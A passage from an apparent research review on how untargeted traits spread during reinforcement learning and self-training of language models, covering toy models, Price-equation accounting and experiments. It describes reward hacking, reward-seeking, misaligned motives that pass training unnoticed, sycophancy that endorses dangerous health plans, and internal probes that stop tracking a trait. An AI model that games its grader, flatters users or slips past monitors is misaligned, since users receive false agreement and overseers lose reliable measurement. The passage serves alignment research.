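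A passenger trait can spread and then decline if it is most common with a method that is only second best. Suppose poor, decent and excellent methods pass the filter 20%, 60% and 90% of the time, and initially produce 60%, 38% and 2% of outputs. The trait appears in half of the outputs that use a decent method and a tenth of the rest. With the same filter and prompts throughout, the trait climbs from 25% to 42% of outputs in three rounds as decent methods displace poor ones, then falls to 20% by the tenth round as excellent methods take over. A study that ended after three rounds would have shown only growth.

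Changing the prompts can reverse a trait more abruptly. If users mostly suggest the right answer in the old prompts but a wrong one in the new prompts, selection starts to reduce the habit of adopting suggestions.

Self-training can also lower a model's pass rate on some problems while raising it on others. Xu and colleagues chose 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time. After self-training, between 88 and 106 of them had gone from solved to unsolved, compared with 8 for a model that had not been trained. Because the problems were borderline, these counts overstate how much a model forgets on an ordinary mix. But if a model starts failing problems it used to solve, the gap between outputs with a trait and outputs without it may widen again on those problems.

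### Carrying the trait to new prompts

If every round uses new prompts, only the part of the change that carries over to them can compound. For example, if a model learns to check its arithmetic only on the 256 problems it trained on, the next round starts from the original rate of checking, and the trait never grows beyond its first small gain.

Partial losses are enough to stop growth. Many reinforcement learning set-ups penalise moving away from the starting model, which pulls every trait back towards its original level. For example, the helpful trait has a factor of 1.2. If each round also removes a tenth of the trait's total change in log odds since the start, the trait levels off at 36%, although the gap in pass rates never closes.

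### When two behaviours earn the same reward

So far, a trait has needed a gap in pass rates to grow. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result, describes a toy model in which a trait can grow without one. The model chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. Each action has a logit, a number that determines its probability relative to the others. A step of training changes an action's logit in proportion to

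probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward).

The second factor is the same for both good actions, so the more common one gets the larger push. That makes it even more common, and the ratio between the two keeps growing as long as the bad action has any probability left.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a model chooses between two good actions, which each earn 1, and a bad one, which earns 0. It starts with probabilities of 12% and 8% for the good actions and 80% for the bad one, so the more common good action accounts for 60% of successes. That share rises to 77% by the time the pass rate reaches 90%, and to 89% at a pass rate of 99%.

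A filter followed by perfect fine-tuning would leave that share at 60%, so the difference comes from the learning step. In this toy model, the first step of fine-tuning on the kept outputs points in the same direction as Geodesic's rule, so it also favours the more common action. Further steps on the same data correct the imbalance, but only if training continues until the model matches the kept proportions, which doesn't happen in a pipeline that draws new samples after a few steps. It is an open question whether language models behave this way, since they don't store a separate logit for each whole answer. Geodesic lists the effect of representing the choice in other ways as a topic for further study.

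Chance can have the same effect as a head start. In simulated runs that began with the two good actions equally likely, some runs ended up mostly with one and some mostly with the other, depending on what they happened to sample early. Larger batches and smaller steps made the runs differ less. A trait that grows in one training run may therefore have grown by luck, and researchers need several runs from the same starting point to tell luck from selection.

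Another toy model has unequal rewards. An honest attempt succeeds 80% of the time, while a hack, which gets the reward without doing the task, always succeeds. If both start equally likely, the model learns to hack. If the hack starts rare, the model learns the honest solution first because it samples that far more often. But the hack's reward is still above average, so the hack keeps growing more common and eventually takes over. With small batches, in some runs the model found the hack early even from starting points where the average path led to the honest solution first. A low rate of hacking partway through training is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low.

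Geodesic applies the same mathematics to motives. Two patterns of reasoning, one aligned with what the developers want and one not, do equally well on the training tasks and lead to different behavior only on other tasks. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two have identical success curves in training but behave differently on new tasks, because the pattern that was more common at the start comes to dominate. The group presents these mathematical models as illustrations of what might happen and says they do not prove that it happens in language models.

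### Does varied training favour general strategies?

Training on more tasks can favor a general strategy that helps a little on every task over a local trick that helps a lot on one. Suppose a model gets 20 updates, and each update multiplies the odds of the general strategy by 1.1 on all tasks and the odds of a local trick by 1.2 on the task it belongs to. If all 20 updates use one task, the trick's odds grow by a factor of 38 and the general strategy's by 6.7. If the updates are spread evenly over ten tasks, the odds of each task's trick grow by a factor of only 1.44, because it gets two updates, while the general strategy's still grow by 6.7. This arithmetic generously assumes that whatever the model learns about the general strategy on one task carries over completely to the others.

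Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments (training tasks together with their scoring), such as seeking reward. The prediction comes from Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that a team from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed to identify and measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Unlike the Price equation, the framework is meant to trace a change to its causes, so that developers who find a misaligned trait spreading can act on the pressure behind it. The team tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

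Reward-seeking means choosing actions by what the model believes its grader will reward. It is a natural candidate for a general strategy because every training task has a grader. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy model of how reward-seeking might emerge, supplies the missing rule for how pass rates change. It assigns separate success rates on each task to outputs that reason about reward and outputs that don't. Both rates can climb to 100%, and each climbs faster the more often the model produces that kind of output.

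In a single environment, reward-seeking can displace the direct approach in two ways. It may start with a higher success rate and take over before the direct approach catches up, or it may start at the same rate and improve faster. The post calls the speed of improvement "learnability". A trait with no advantage in the first round can therefore still spread if its success rate rises faster with practice than the alternative's.

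When training uses many environments, progress in one also helps in others, especially similar ones. For cases where reward-seeking starts with an advantage, the post calculates how many environments it needs to dominate by the end of training. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and each tenfold cut in its starting rate multiplies that number by about the same factor. Simulations with unequal environments gave the same overall result, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and carried over between environments at least as well as direct skills did.

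Most of the argument depends on that proviso. If a model can reason about graders in general but has to learn afresh what each one rewards, reward-seeking may carry over less well than ordinary skill. The toy model also assumes that getting better at the task itself does not improve outputs that reason about reward, which the post says is probably unrealistic. The post considers a version without this assumption and predicts that reward-seeking would win more easily there. The toy model also runs training until nothing changes, so it does not directly address what happens when the budget is fixed.

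A reader of the post had the opposite worry, that reward-seeking might depend on skill at each task. A model would then gain more by improving that skill directly than by learning to think about its grader. The same reader noted that arithmetic also generalises well. Varied training should favour arithmetic and careful reading for the same reason that it favours reward-seeking, so the prediction is only that training will favour general strategies, not which of them it will favour most.

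Results from real models are mixed so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that reward-seeking grew during training of an OpenAI model, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in the open model Olmo 3.

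## Experiments that track an untargeted trait under a correctness reward

Besides running simulations, Soubki and colleagues trained two small language models on arithmetic, with a reward based only on the final answer, and measured properties the reward did not target. In the first experiment, they measured the habit of following a user's suggestion. In the second, they measured the strength of 15 features of the model's internal activity.

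### Following a user's hint

In the first experiment, Soubki and colleagues generated four-option arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, where the answer is 348 and the wrong options are within 20 of it. Each prompt included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B", and an instruction to work the problem out before choosing. The reward was 1 for the correct letter and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint.

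The trained model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time in five conditions, and a sixth condition had no hints. Each condition had three runs with different random seeds. Each run made 100 updates with a simplified form of GRPO, and each update used 16 new questions with eight answers per question.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers showed the model 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score was the rate at which the model chose a wrong option when the hint named it, minus the rate at which it chose the same option when the hint named a different wrong one. The subtraction removes mistakes the model would have made anyway. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. The test hints used wordings that did not appear in training.

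| Hints right in training | Pass rate from guessing among the other three options | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 17% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 8% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 3% | 2 of 3 |
| No hints | – | 0 of 3 |

The models trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly when the questions had no hint. This model could therefore learn the task, and the runs that ended in copying produced a worse solution than it could have learned.

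The researchers also added up the selection terms from the Price equation over the 100 updates. Averaged over seeds, the total differed from the measured change in sycophancy by less than 0.016 in every condition. The match confirms the accounting, but no one could have used it to predict which runs would become sycophantic.

### Copying hints earned reward

Soubki and colleagues' analogy with the widowbird's tail treats a hitchhiking trait as one that spreads without helping the model earn the reward. Copying hints, however, can help. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, while a copied answer is right as often as the hints are. When at least 50% of the hints are correct, a model that can't yet do the arithmetic scores better by copying than by guessing.

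A short calculation gives the point at which it stops being helpful. Suppose the model copies the hint in some answers and works the problem out in others, and let p be the share of hints that are right and q the share of worked answers that are right. GRPO compares answers to the same question, which all have the same hint. If the hint is right, copied answers pass more often than worked ones by 1 − q. If it is wrong, they pass less often by q. The average advantage of copying is

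p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

Ignoring the extra weight GRPO gives to very easy and very hard questions, copying spreads as long as the hints are right more often than the model's own arithmetic. When hints are right 90% of the time, copying spreads until the model gets 90% of its worked answers right, but when hints are right 10% of the time, it stops spreading almost immediately.

The results fit this, but there were only 15 runs. All five sycophantic runs were among the nine whose hints were at least 50% accurate, and none were among the six whose hints were at most 25% accurate. If hint accuracy made no difference, that split would occur about 4% of the time. A difference between one run in three and two in three is too small to be informative by itself.

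The experiment shows that a reward for correct answers can produce a model that agrees with users who are wrong. But it had no condition that could show a passenger trait spreading in a language model. The sycophancy was visible only because all the test hints were wrong. If a model learned to copy hints that were right 90% of the time, a developer who tested it with equally reliable hints would just see 90% accuracy.

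### Why runs with the same settings diverged

Even when hints were right 90% of the time, only two in three runs ended up following nearly every wrong hint. The seeds changed which questions a run saw and which answers it sampled. Within a seed, every condition used the same underlying questions.

GRPO can turn such small differences into large ones here, because whichever habit gets ahead in the early updates tends to stay ahead. If all eight answers to a question copy the hint, they earn equal rewards and the question provides no training signal. This happens on about two thirds of questions when the model copies in 95% of its answers, and on more than nine in ten when it copies in 99%. A model that has learned to copy also rarely works a problem out, so it gets little practice at arithmetic. A model that has learned arithmetic gets equal rewards on most questions too, because all eight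 answers earn a reward of 1.

The length limit may have favored copying. Answers could be at most 56 tokens long, and an answer that reached the limit before giving its letter earned no reward. That leaves little room for worked arithmetic but plenty for repeating a letter from the prompt. Soubki and colleagues did not vary the limit, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

### Fifteen internal features

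In the second experiment, the traits were features of a model's internal activity, found with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks the activity into many features, each active on only some text. The autoencoder had 32,768 features and read the activity at layer 12 of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a 24-layer model with 2 billion parameters. An output's score on a feature was the feature's highest activation in that output.

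Before training, they measured how each feature's score correlated with correct answers on GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems. They picked the five features with the highest correlations (about 0.25 to 0.27), the five with the lowest (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five with correlations near zero as controls. They then did three training runs of 20 GRPO updates each, rewarding only correct answers.

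The positively correlated features generally grew stronger and the negatively correlated ones weaker, while the controls stayed near their starting levels overall. This result is more informative than the accounting, because the researchers chose the features and predicted their directions before training. The accounting was also accurate. Across single updates, predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.98, and the line relating them had a slope of 1.02.

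Nearly all the change in the features came early, and they levelled off by about the third to fifth update, although accuracy on the training questions kept climbing, from 16% in the first few batches to 63% in the last few. Passenger traits level off like this, but so do helpful traits once they have given all the benefit they can. Nobody worked out what the features represent, so we can't tell which kind they are. Some may relate to stopping after the answer. The prompt consisted of worked examples followed by the new question, and the checker read the last answer line in the output. If a base model solved the problem and then went on to invent more questions, the checker would have marked it wrong, and a model could learn to stop within three updates.

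The researchers kept the transmission term at zero by training only the layers after layer 12. When they repeated the experiment with ordinary training, which changes every layer, the same text no longer got the same feature scores. The transmission term then averaged 55.2% of the size of the observed change for the five positively correlated features and 2.1% for the five negatively correlated ones.

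Over the first three updates, outputs that strongly activated one feature became more common, which by itself would have raised the feature's average activation by about 0.10. But the same text also came to activate the feature less, which lowered the average by about 0.15. Because the average fell overall, someone who tracked only that number might have concluded that training selected against the feature. The original estimates used few effective samples (6 to 12 out of 512), but the researchers repeated the measurement with fresh outputs and got the same signs, positive for the first effect and negative for the second, in all three runs.

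When researchers use a fixed internal probe to monitor a safety-relevant trait, a falling reading can mean either that the model shows the trait less often or that the probe no longer tracks it.

### Settling on one answer format

A larger set of experiments tracked a trait that anyone can read off the page. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so that they knew which habits the models had learned and from where. Besides general mathematical text, the training data included up to three sets of solved problems, each with its own recognisable format:

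- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, solved by a short Python function with a fixed name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, solved by code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, solved in ordinary prose.

The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K questions with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, regardless of its format. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched to writing almost only TinyGSM-style functions within its first pass over the questions, and its accuracy rose fastest during the switch.

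A format could win without being the most common one at the start. One small model was trained on one pass through TinyGSM and four through OpenMathInstruct1. It began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up using the TinyGSM format. In most runs, the winner was the format in which the model was most accurate at the start, as expected when selecting for correct answers.

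The exceptions are hard to explain. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar mix of answer formats, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate. But it settled on OpenMathInstruct1, and its accuracy suffered. GRPO runs from the same two starting models converged on the same formats as before, so luck in sampling is probably not the reason. At 1 billion parameters, a model pretrained on all three sets converged on prose, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM.

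Starting accuracy may be the wrong thing to compare. A format that the model uses only for easy questions will look more accurate than it is. Formats can also improve at different speeds. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the larger model had more capacity to get answers right in prose, in which case prose had more potential even though it started out less accurate. This is an observed case of the "learnability" advantage from the toy model of reward-seeking, or of something like it.

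Format is mostly a helpful trait here, since it affects how often a small model gets the sum right. The choice of quotation marks around the note at the top of each function doesn't help, because Python runs the function identically either way. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM problems used a mixture of quotation marks at first but settled on one kind during training. That kind may have accompanied more careful solutions, or it may have become dominant by chance, and the experiment doesn't show which.

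The researchers also tried expert iteration, which is filtered self-training in the strict sense. They sampled 64 answers per question, kept the correct ones, removed duplicates and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. Over three rounds, the 150-million-parameter models shifted only modestly towards one format, and their accuracy lagged behind PPO. Zhao and colleagues attribute the slow shift to restarting from the original model each round. Two passes over the data may not be enough for the restarted model to catch up. Removing duplicates could also have contributed. If the model writes the same short program ten times, the ten correct answers become one training example, so a terse, repetitive format loses more examples than prose does.

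A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model also preserved some variety. With PPO at ten times the usual penalty, the small model pretrained on all three sets answered most often in the TinyGSM format but still wrote some answers in prose, with about the same accuracy.

### A habit that grew under random rewards

In all of these experiments, the trait's growth suggests that it went along with correct answers, but does not prove it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that this inference can fail. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using GRPO and a reward decided by a coin toss.

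Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, even though it couldn't run the code. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in 95.6% of its answers. Its accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for a model rewarded for correct answers.

The gain in accuracy is the easier part to explain, because code helped this model and anything that made code more common would raise its score. Answers with code were right 61% of the time and answers without it 28% of the time. (The paper also gives 35% for the second figure, but only 28% is consistent with the model's overall accuracy of 49.4%.) When the researchers made the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4%.

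The reason code became more common is less obvious. A coin-toss reward has no correlation with code or with anything else in the answer. The fact that most rewarded answers used code doesn't explain the increase, because most penalised answers did too and GRPO's scores average zero.

Shao and colleagues attribute the rise in code and accuracy to clipping. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping stops them from raising a token's probability beyond, typically, 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but a token at 85% would reach it only at 102%, which is impossible, so the limit never restricts it. Over many updates, this could favour whatever the model already does often. With clipping switched off, the researchers saw no reliable rise in code or accuracy over 650 updates, though some runs improved and others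 got worse.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. In their runs the model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. The clipping limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary part. They agree that clipping makes outputs less varied under random rewards, but they don't think this explains the gains. However, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives opposite effects on variety for the upper and lower limits.

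Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because a coin toss makes fewer harmful labelling errors on their answers. Their formula measures how far a random reward falls short of a correct one. It also gives an expected push towards correct answers of zero for both strong and weak models, so it can explain why strong models would lose less, but not why they would gain.

Chance deserves more attention than it gets in either paper. In the equivalent biological process, genetic drift, a variant with no effect on survival can spread through a whole population by chance, and is more likely to do so if it is already common. If random rewards leave the expected share of code unchanged at 65%, up to 68% of runs could still reach 95.6%, by a standard result about fair gambles. The other results are weak evidence of a systematic effect. Accuracy rose at all four of the nonzero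 reward probabilities that Shao and colleagues tried, but if each run had a 68% chance of rising by luck, all four would rise about one time in five.

The mechanism is still in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable answer checks, lists clipping, model strength and contamination (the model having seen the test problems in pretraining) as competing explanations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. Contamination can explain a jump in test scores, but it is less helpful in explaining a jump in the use of Python.

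Shao and colleagues found little or no benefit from random rewards in the Llama and OLMo models they tested. Later work suggests that the benefit may not be peculiar to Qwen. Chen and colleagues saw gains in a Llama model that had been trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train a version of OLMo 2 on prompts made of a standard mathematics instruction followed by random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%.

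### Telling selection from amplification

A trait can thus grow a great deal in GRPO training without any correlation with the reward, and its selection term is still positive. An otherwise identical run with a random reward can show how much of the growth depends on correct answers. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a routine control.

Under the same study's true reward, which targeted correct answers, the share of answers with code rose sharply at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in prose. After 150 updates it was 47%, below its starting level, compared with 82% under the random reward. Someone who saw only the random run, or who checked the true run after 15 updates, would conclude that training favors code.

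This objection is weak against Soubki and colleagues' hint experiment, which used no clipping and made only one update per batch. More importantly, the conditions differed only in their hints, and the habit took over only where the hints were more accurate than guessing. A general tendency to amplify common behaviour would not depend on the accuracy of the hints. Drift may still have influenced in which seeds the habit took over.

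The feature experiment had no clipping either, but it also had no run with random rewards, so it is more open to the explanation that training simply made the model favor answers it was already likely to give. Such answers are often correct, so features that go with correct answers may also go with likely ones. If they do, favoring likely answers would raise and lower the same features as rewarding correct answers.

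Amplification of the most common habit can't fully explain the results in *Echo Chamber*, because a format that started at 28% overtook one that started at 62%, and prose became dominant in the larger model despite starting as the least common format. Amplification may still explain the run in which the more common and less accurate format took over. Those runs used clipping at the usual limit. A few repeats from the same starting model, with rewards assigned by coin toss, would show whether the format's takeover depended on rewarding correct answers.

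## Experiments that plant a trait and then train the model on its own outputs

When a habit such as writing Python spreads during training, researchers have to work out afterwards what it was correlated with. They can avoid part of this problem by first fine-tuning a model to show a known trait, then training it on its own outputs and measuring the trait again. Planting a trait also lets them study behaviour that ordinary models show too rarely to measure. But a trait planted with a few dozen examples may be easier to remove than one the model acquired over a long training run, so a fall in the trait in these experiments is weaker evidence than a rise.

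### Four planted traits and one round of training

Africa and Mani planted four traits in seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

- Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that handles only the test cases.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on many subjects that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. The examples here were risky financial advice, and the test was a set of 56 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
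- For sycophancy, the models trained on about 20 problems in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong.
- A spurious correlation is a cue that happens to go with the right answer in training. Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience were positive in training, and the test reversed the link.

Before the next step, the models hacked in 76% of tests on average, agreed with 78% of wrong answers, followed the false cue in 40% of reviews and gave misaligned answers to 18% of the open-ended questions.

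Each model with a planted trait then answered new prompts. A labelling method turned its answers into training texts, and the model trained on those texts for one round. None of the methods checked answers against a known solution. The table shows the average change in each trait, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The last two rows are controls, which Africa and Mani ran on four of the five models.

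| Method | Text the model trains on | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The one of three samples that the model finds most probable per token | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three differently generated answers, as ranked by another model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | An answer that agrees with the model's answer in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
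| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | One answer, with the model's own score written in front | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Greedy self-training | One answer, built from the most probable token at each step | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Outside reward model | The sample that a separate reward model scores highest | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |

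Individual runs varied a great deal, so Africa and Mani mainly counted how often each trait fell. Leaving out the two controls, emergent misalignment fell in 115 of 160 runs, reward hacking in 111 of 175, spurious correlations in 86 of 173 and sycophancy in only 43 of 174. (That makes 682 runs. The paper's text says 602, because it counts 80 runs for two further methods where the tables list 160.)

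Those two methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with an added cue, such as a user's wrong answer. They train the model so that its output or internal activity on the cued prompt matches that on the plain one. The methods reduced reward hacking by 48.5 and 55.2 points and emergent misalignment by about 17 points each, but increased sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 points. Earlier researchers had used the same methods to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their models already being sycophantic on the plain prompts, which meant that the training target contained the trait.

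The large falls may partly reflect damage to the models. The paper reports scores of 26% and 28% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, after these two methods, compared with about 52% after the others. Guessing would score 25%, and a model that can hardly answer questions is also bad at hacking tests. But the paper's breakdown by base model doesn't match these averages, so the figures need checking.

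Model size also mattered. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose by an average of 23.0 points and fell in none of the ten runs. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22.2 points. Spurious correlations fell by an average of 25.5 points, so the small overall change in that trait reflects large changes in opposite directions that offset each other. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the behaviour more stable under self-training. Each combination was run with only one seed, so this is tentative and needs further testing.

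### One model accounts for most of the rise in sycophancy

Sycophancy fell in 43 of 174 runs, but the runs are not independent. They come from at most 27 sycophantic models, each put through several methods, so the paper's tiny p-values overstate the evidence. The count also treats a run with no change as a failure to reduce sycophancy. If a model already agreed with every wrong answer, its sycophancy could only fall or stay the same, and staying the same would count against the method.

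The average rise comes mostly from one model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points over the first five methods in the table for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. It fell by 0.2 points for the instruction-tuned version and rose by an average of 4.2 points across all five smaller models. If these figures come from the same runs, the average rise for the other three models was less than one point.

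Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects a model against this effect. That may be right, but an instruction-tuned model that started close to 100% would also show little increase, because it had little room to rise. Two of the other three models were also base models, so being a base model isn't enough to produce a large rise.

### Is selection responsible?

In greedy self-training, the model writes one answer per prompt and trains on it without any scoring. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment still fell, so those falls don't require selection among answers. Sycophancy barely changed under greedy self-training, but it rose under four of the five methods that score, compare or revise answers. Africa and Mani infer from this contrast that scoring and selection drive the rise in sycophancy.

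Africa and Mani's own results make that doubtful. Self-refinement and self-rewarding raised sycophancy most, though neither chooses among candidates, and sycophancy fell slightly with diverse decoding, which does. Most of the other methods also differ from greedy self-training because they sample with some randomness, a confound Africa and Mani acknowledge. When they compared each method with greedy self-training on the same models and seeds, only multi-view had a significantly larger effect on sycophancy (7.2 points, p = 0.042, uncorrected for the number of comparisons).

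Rejection sampling with an outside reward model is closer to what companies do. Sycophancy again tended to rise, and it fell in only 2 of 20 runs. But the average rise was just 1.5 points, and the results on the other three traits were almost the same as with greedy self-training.

Even that small rise may not be hitchhiking. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the covariance, in the starting model's outputs, between endorsing the user's belief and the learned reward. If the reward model learned from people who like agreement, the reward is faulty, and the rescoring test would show it.

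The claim about selection also fits poorly with two other findings in the same paper. One is that scores barely predicted misalignment. The share of candidate answers showing the trait usually varied by less than ten points across the range of scores, so under Proposition 3.2 selection could have only a small effect. If the share rises steadily by ten points from the lowest score to the highest, the highest-scoring of three samples lies on average three quarters of the way up, and choosing it adds about 2.5 points. That is more than half of the average rise in sycophancy, but far less than the 19.8 points on the base Llama model.

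Africa and Mani also varied the number of candidates per prompt from 1 to 16. A single candidate, which leaves nothing to select, reduced the trait as much as larger numbers did, or nearly as much. They ran this test only for reward hacking on Llama 3.1 8B, so the result doesn't contradict a claim about sycophancy. A single random sample per prompt, drawn with the usual randomness, would be the right control for sycophancy too.

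The test is also too noisy to show much about reward hacking. The paper gives a starting rate of 22.8% and changes between −22.0% and +9.8%. These are probably relative changes, not percentage points, because 41 hacks in 180 answers would give the starting rate and nearly all the changes are whole multiples of 1/41. A related table with the same starting rate also lists a fall of 39%, which is impossible in percentage points. The 22.0% fall would then be nine fewer hacks in 180 answers, and two tests of an unchanged model would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

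So the labelling procedure can change a trait a lot without any correctness filter, but Africa and Mani have not isolated the part of it that makes sycophancy rise. They suspect that the procedure itself shifts the training texts, which is plausible here. For instance, asking for an improved draft might by itself produce more agreeable text.

### Repeated rounds without a filter

A single round of self-training can't show whether a change compounds. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own outputs for many rounds. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They planted seven traits: "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, harmful advice, and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA. Another model scored each trait from 1 to 100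 based on answers to 12 questions. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in any round from the fourth onward was at least 15 points higher than it was just after planting.

In the supervised experiments, each round consisted of sampling answers to requests for everyday advice and fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on all of them. Most traits faded or held steady. With 250 or 1,000 sampled answers per round, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, and in one set of runs it lasted 20 rounds without growing.

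The Price equation predicts this. Without a filter, no output is favored over another, so the expected selection term is zero and only chance or imperfect copying can change how common the trait is. Chance matters more in small samples. If half of a model's outputs show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 is typically off by about 9 percentage points, and in a sample of 1,000 by less than 2. The few cases of growth tended to come from small samples. For example, superstitious optimism grew when Roe and colleagues planted it with 24 examples and sampled 30 or 40 answers per round. With 26 planting examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

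Some growth was repeatable, so chance in sampling does not fully explain it. Roe and colleagues reran settings in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. Starting from the same planted-trait model, 43 of 170 repeats showed growth, including 20 of 30 for hopelessness. When they also repeated the planting, only 1 of 170 did. Something particular to the original planted-trait models therefore favoured growth. Planting was also sensitive to the number of examples. For hopelessness, the model scored about 5 with 14 examples, about 40 with 16, and over 80 with 18. A repeat could therefore easily start with almost no trait to amplify.

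Roe and colleagues also had models write free-form documents, to imitate a future in which most web text used for pretraining comes from earlier models. They tested bliss, harmful advice and pessimism about NVIDIA on four models, and the trait grew in 12 of 270 trials. In the clearest cases, the growth appeared with 30 documents per round but not with 50. A single high score in a late round counted as growth, so some of the 12 may be noise.

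### Continuing from the last model or restarting

The exception was preference training. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each round continued from the latest model, bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly over a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew at all. Growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

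| Training | Each round restarts from the original model | Each round continues from the last model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, repeats of cases where hopelessness had grown | Growth in 20 of 30 | Growth in 16 of 30 |
| Documents | Growth in 12 of 270 | No growth in the one model tested |
| Preference pairs | Little or no growth | Growth in most settings |

To grow over several rounds, the trait therefore needs both training that continues from the last model and a steady push in one direction, which the preference pairs supply. If one round can at most double a trait's odds, six rounds that each continue from the last model can multiply them by up to 64, while six rounds that each restart can at most double them.

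Restarting may protect less well when each round trains for longer. If DPO ran until it reached its exact optimum, the new probability of an answer would be proportional to

starting probability × (latest model's probability / original model's probability)^(1/β),

where β is a setting that limits how far the model moves. Roe and colleagues used values from 0.025 to 0.4. At β = 0.1, a restarted model would end up ten times as far from the original, in log odds, as the model that wrote the preferred answers, so the trait would grow even with restarts. One pass over at most 160 pairs, as in their main experiments, doesn't come close to that optimum. The one restarted set-up in which they did see growth combined an undiminished learning rate with a large set of pairs, and there the trait stopped growing after the second round.

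The preference rule also comes close to rewarding the trait directly, because it favours whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original, and after planting, that is mainly the planted trait. The experiment is a good model of users who consistently prefer a certain tone, but it provides less evidence about traits that merely accompany something useful. Roe and colleagues tried drawing the rejected answers from the model two rounds back, which differs less from the latest model, and the trait they tested, superstitious optimism, still grew.

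### Growth often came with a loss of coherence

In the supervised and document experiments, models whose trait grew usually became worse at writing. The most superstitious model answered almost entirely in lucky emojis, which earned it nearly the highest possible trait score. Hopeless models repeated apologies or echoed the prompt. Developers would notice these failures long before release, and Roe and colleagues see the loss of coherence as a natural limit on the trait's growth.

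Incoherence limits amplification less for the traits that matter most. Models with amplified sycophancy praised plans to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils, in repetitive but readable prose. With continued preference training, coherence scores mostly stayed high, though sentences became much shorter. A filter would weaken this limit further, because a correctness check would discard strings of emojis but keep a fluent, correct answer that flatters the user.

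### A passenger trait with a quality judge

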